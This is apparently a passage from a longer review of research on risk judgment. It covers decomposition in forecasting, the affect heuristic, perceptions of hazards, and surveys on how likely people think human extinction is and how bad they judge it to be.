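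Estimating probabilities is a harder test of decomposition, and closer to what assessing an extinction scenario requires. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants forecast an adversary's actions directly, worked through decomposition tasks and then had a chance to revise. Sixty-nine percent kept their original forecasts. Those who changed them improved their Brier score by 0.05 on average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Raising a forecast from 70 to 80 percent for an event that then happens improves the score by 0.05. The gain is useful, but participants chose whether to revise, and those who did might also have improved by reconsidering their forecasts without decomposition.

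The evidence is stronger for time series, such as monthly sales. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes Edmundson's 1990 software, which had people identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before they forecast. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones and about as good as statistical ones. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 yearly series, including car and airline accidents, into parts according to the forces pushing them up or down. Errors fell by more than half when the parts were reasonably predictable and the forces on each part pushed it in one direction. Otherwise, decomposition made little difference.

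*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found hardly any evidence that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of whether something will happen. It points out that splitting a forecast into a trend and a season is very different from splitting it into a chain of steps. The review quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group, and that many others had simply assumed the benefit. Several critics argue that multiplying probabilities makes events look less likely than they are. If a forecaster cautiously gives each of seven steps a probability of 0.8 when the right figure is 0.95, the product is 0.21 instead of 0.70.

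*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports more encouraging results from two experiments. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either giving a probability directly or giving conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The combined probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Part of the benefit came from moderating judgments that were too extreme, which helps on general-knowledge questions but could hurt accuracy when the right answer is close to zero. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of events has the opposite effect, since each added event lowers the result.

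Decomposition can also make judgments worse. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that people who insist on dividing a problem at the expense of simplicity may reach poorer conclusions than they would unaided. Goodwin and Wright, whom Lawrence and colleagues cite, give two reasons: the parts may be less familiar than the whole, and making many judgments is tiring.

### Quantities with no known answer

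MacGregor could calculate that decomposition had cut the error ratio from 93 to 1.86 because someone had counted the car accidents. Nobody can calculate an error ratio for the probability of human extinction. Researchers can still check whether people agree about that probability, but people can agree closely on a figure that is far too low, as they did when estimating car accidents.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much either, since no one will be around to score the forecasts if extinction happens. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and people survive, their Brier scores will differ by only about one millionth, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of 100.

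A chain of disasters also does not clearly meet MacGregor's own rule that the parts must be easier to judge than the whole. The chance of a war may be easier to judge, because people can draw on records of wars and crises, but the chance that the last survivors of a collapsed civilization would fail to recover probably is not.

Researchers could get somewhat closer by testing very small probabilities that they can check. MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with tiny numbers as well as huge ones. They gave the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million, but their experiment included no such number. A good result on botulism would show that people can estimate a very small probability by parts, at least for a cause of death that doctors already record.

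## Surveys and experiments on how people perceive large risks

Researchers can measure how likely people think extinction is, and how much it worries them, without knowing its true probability. MacGregor spent much of his career studying perceptions of risk like these, mostly for hazards far smaller than extinction.

### Dread and familiarity

The usual method dates from 1978, when Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and power mowers, on nine scales. These included whether the people at risk had chosen it, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, how well scientists understood it, and whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it.

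Researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. In later studies, with more hazards and more scales, two factors accounted for most of the differences in ratings. One combines dread with lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential. The other describes hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and bicycles scored low. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

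Extinction would get the highest possible score for catastrophic potential, but people don't necessarily dread it. The factors describe how hazards differ on average, so an individual hazard can be an exception.

### The affect heuristic

The 1978 study also found that people tended to judge hazards less risky when they saw them as more beneficial. People usually rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Actual risks and benefits should rise together, if they are related at all, because governments tend to ban things that are very dangerous and of little use.

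Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) explain this by affect, the feeling that something is good or bad. Their paper, *The affect heuristic*, is a reprint of a 2002 chapter of which MacGregor was the fourth author. People's mental images of objects and events carry such feelings. When people judge a hazard, they consult the feeling, which is quicker than weighing the evidence. Someone who dislikes pesticides will therefore judge their risk to be high and their benefit low.

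In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2004), the same four researchers distinguished slow, analytic thinking, which uses logic and evidence, from fast, experiential thinking, which uses images and associations. They regarded feeling as more than a source of mistakes. They described patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio whose brain damage had impaired their ability to feel but not their intelligence. In a card game, these patients kept choosing decks with large payoffs and occasional catastrophic losses, which other players learned to avoid.

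However, people's feelings respond oddly to numbers. In an experiment by Slovic, people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 for a measure expected to save 150 lives and 13.6 for one expected to save 98 percent of 150 lives. A figure of 98 percent is easy to recognize as close to the maximum, while it is hard to get a feeling for how good saving 150 lives is.

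When an outcome evokes strong feelings, people can pay too little attention to its probability. Imagining a lottery win feels much the same whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The wording of a probability can also change what people imagine. When forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read that 20 out of every 100 patients like a certain man would commit violence, 41 percent refused to discharge him, compared with 21 percent when they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of committing violence. The first wording seems to have made them picture the violent patients. Surveys about extinction could have the same problem, since "a 10 percent chance" and "one future in ten" may feel different.

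### Tests of the heuristic

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), working without MacGregor, tested whether changing people's judgment of risks would also change their judgment of benefits, and vice versa. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated both again. A student who judged risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change the rating for whichever one the text left out.

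After reading about the safety of nuclear power, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Individual students followed this pattern much less consistently. Across 657 trials (one student reading about one technology), the text moved the rating it was aimed at in the intended direction only half the time. The other rating also moved as predicted in 45 percent of those trials, or fewer than a quarter of all trials, and moved the opposite way in 23 percent of them.

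In their other experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 hazards, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Finucane and her colleagues expected hurried people to rely more on feeling. The average student's risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The gap was larger when the researchers compared students with each other on one hazard at a time, with correlations of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relationship "increased greatly" under time pressure, which is fair for the second comparison but not for the first.

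In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

| Text | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
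| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Reading that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that this information may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

The replication makes it hard to doubt that judgments of risk and benefit influence each other. But neither team showed that feelings cause this. People asked about the risk of nuclear power might subtract its benefits from its dangers and report the result. That reasoning would produce the same pattern.

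A survey of British toxicologists, which Slovic and colleagues also describe, measured feeling directly. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items from bad to good, then judged the risk of an exposure to each that was less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All the risks should have looked small at such low doses, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the exposure riskier for chemicals they had rated worse, with a median correlation of −0.50. The order of cause and effect is still uncertain, because a toxicologist may feel that benzene is bad because larger doses of it cause cancer.

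### Worry, planetary samples and Y2K

MacGregor also studied worry, which differs from perceived risk. A person can believe that an asteroid impact would be disastrous and hardly ever think about it. His 1991 paper in *Risk Analysis* examined worry about technological activities alongside the other concerns in life that compete for people's attention.

How much people worry about a risk seems closely tied to how much they want done about it. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2000), questioned 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. Worry largely explained why some respondents wanted more action than others. Worry depended in turn on how probable respondents thought the harm was, and the experts gave lower probabilities. Because the study used a questionnaire, wanting action might also have led people to report more worry.

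Of the hazards MacGregor studied, contamination from returned planetary samples probably comes closest to an extinction scenario. The chance of bringing back a dangerous organism is thought to be tiny and there is no precedent, but the harm might spread worldwide. Race and MacGregor's 2000 journal article combined a survey of microbiologists with focus groups of lay people. MacGregor's reports on the topic for Decision Research include one with Race, in 2001, on the perceptions of microbiologists, the scientists best placed to judge such an organism. Focus groups help researchers learn what people ask and misunderstand when they first hear of a hazard, but they are too small to show how common an opinion is.

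MacGregor wrote a chapter on the Y2K problem for a 2003 book on the social amplification of risk, the process by which news media and institutions make a danger seem larger or smaller. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that power, banking and transport would fail when 1999 became 2000. In American polls, the number of people expecting major problems fell steeply as the date approached. The chapter's subtitle includes the term "risk adaptation" as well as amplification.

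The history of Y2K would be a poor guide to how public worry about extinction might change, though any comparison between the two is an inference and not a finding of MacGregor's. Y2K had a fixed date, a known cause and engineers who could report their progress, so people had reasons to become calmer. Most routes to extinction have none of these. Public worry about them could stay low for decades or rise suddenly after a frightening event.

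### How many people expect extinction

For the 2009 issue, Tonn analysed a public survey from 2004. Almost 600 people answered it on the web, and 45 percent of them believed that humans would become extinct. Many of these thought extinction could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others thought it was 5,000 or more years away.

Tonn used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to the chance of expecting human extinction, holding the others constant. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. The expectation was also more common among older people and those who thought humans have little control over their future, as well as people who thought about the future more often and could imagine possible futures more easily.

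This last result suggests that the 45 percent may be too high for the general public. People who think about the future a lot were more inclined to expect extinction, and they were presumably also the most willing to complete a web survey about it. The relationships between beliefs may be more reliable than the percentage, but a self-selected sample can distort them too.

In the 2015 issue, *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a four-country survey from early 2013. The survey used a commercial panel of 2,073 people, with quotas for age, sex and region, and covered only the next 100 years. Twenty-four percent of respondents put the chance of human extinction in that period at 50 percent or more, ranging from 19 percent in Britain to 30 percent in the United States. The average estimate was about 25 percent.

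These figures are hard to reconcile with Tonn's. If the risk were 25 percent in every century, the chance of extinction would be 76 percent over 500 years and 94 percent over 1,000. Yet most of Tonn's respondents did not believe that humans would ever become extinct. The samples differed, and people might think the coming century unusually dangerous, but it seems more likely that many people don't treat such answers as probabilities they could multiply. The two surveys also found opposite relationships with age. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 28 percent of the youngest group put the risk at 50 percent or more, compared with 14 percent of the oldest. Tonn's older respondents may have been thinking about the distant future, which Randle and Eckersley excluded.

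Their 11-point answer scale may also have affected the results. It ran from "no chance, almost no chance" to practically certain, so someone who thought the risk was 3 percent had to choose between almost nothing and about 10 percent. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) found that Americans' median estimate for this century was only 5 percent. A few very high answers can raise an average but not a median, so the two surveys may differ less than they appear to.

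The form of the question also changes the answers in surveys about what would cause extinction. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. They estimated that 58 percent of the public would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9 percent AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, people instead chose up to three causes from a list. Fewer chose climate change (38 percent) and more chose AI (17 percent).

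YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while most of Elsey and Moss's named three, which would lower most of YouGov's percentages. AI's percentage was still higher in YouGov's survey. Perhaps people find AI plausible as a cause only once someone mentions it, or worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves. AI has advanced so quickly since then that both figures for it are probably out of date. The order of the other causes is more informative, but it doesn't show how likely respondents thought extinction was, because someone who considers it practically impossible can still name three causes.

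The psychologist Matthew Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilization, and some the destruction of the Earth. For some, the transformation leads to a utopia. Billet and his colleagues ran six pilot studies in Canada and the United States to develop a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, as described in PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. They found that attitudes to global risks depend partly on how soon people expect the end, how they think it will come and what part they expect to play in it. A survey that reports only how many people expect "the end" would combine people who fear it with people who look forward to it.

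Expecting extinction does not seem to make people more eager to prevent it. Among Randle and Eckersley's respondents who put the risk at 50 percent or more, 77 percent agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, compared with 78 percent of the rest. The first group were more likely to agree that the future looks grim and people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love (60 percent against 44 percent).

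### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild and civilization might last for millions of years.

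In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge human extinction, in experiments that Warren (2019) describes in *We’re not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*. In a first survey, almost 80 percent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad. The researchers then divided 1,251 British people into five groups. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of this group thought that going from 80 to 100 percent killed was worse than going from none to 80 percent.

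People could reason their way to that answer by counting deaths. With 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the first step kills about 6.2 billion and the second about 1.5 billion. Two other groups read versions that drew less attention to human deaths. In one, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and in the other it struck zebras. About 45 percent of each group thought the second step was worse.

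The last two groups had a reason to consider the long term. One group read a reminder that people could recover from the smaller catastrophe but that extinction would leave humanity no future, and about half of that group chose the second step. The other group read that humanity would go on to a utopia unless it became extinct, and more than three-quarters chose the second step. The reminder is the better test of whether people overlook the future, because it adds almost nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves. The utopia makes survival more valuable, so people had good reason to change their answer.

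In the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), Schubert and his colleagues concluded that lay people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most have thought little about it. People who did better on a test of overriding a quick, wrong answer were more likely to think the second step worse. That supports the idea that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view, although people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways.

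### Whether affect explains weak concern

One possible explanation for these results comes from a 2004 paper by Slovic, MacGregor and their co-authors, who argued that feelings respond strongly to the difference between no deaths and one death but barely distinguish 500 deaths from 600. If the same holds for billions, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity may already feel about as bad as anything can, so the death of the rest would add little horror. This is an inference that MacGregor did not make in the paper, which wasn't about extinction. The explanation fits the answers of Schubert's first group, but people who simply compared the numbers of deaths would have given the same answers.

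The affect heuristic also fits too many possible results. It predicts that people who dread extinction will give even a tiny probability great weight and worry more than the numbers justify, while people who feel only a vague unease will worry too little. Either level of concern would seem to confirm the theory unless someone measured the feeling separately. Slovic and colleagues measured such feelings by asking people for the first images that a word brought to mind and having them rate each from very negative to very positive. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of extinction, allows that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it, so the ratings might not all be negative.

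It is also unclear whether people care little about extinction. In five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues found that participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted it to have far more resources. But participants thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority, well above the 5 percent that the median American expected. Most of them apparently cared about extinction but placed it among several other serious problems. A person could rank it that way because they feel little about it, think poverty or disease is more urgent, or believe little can be done.
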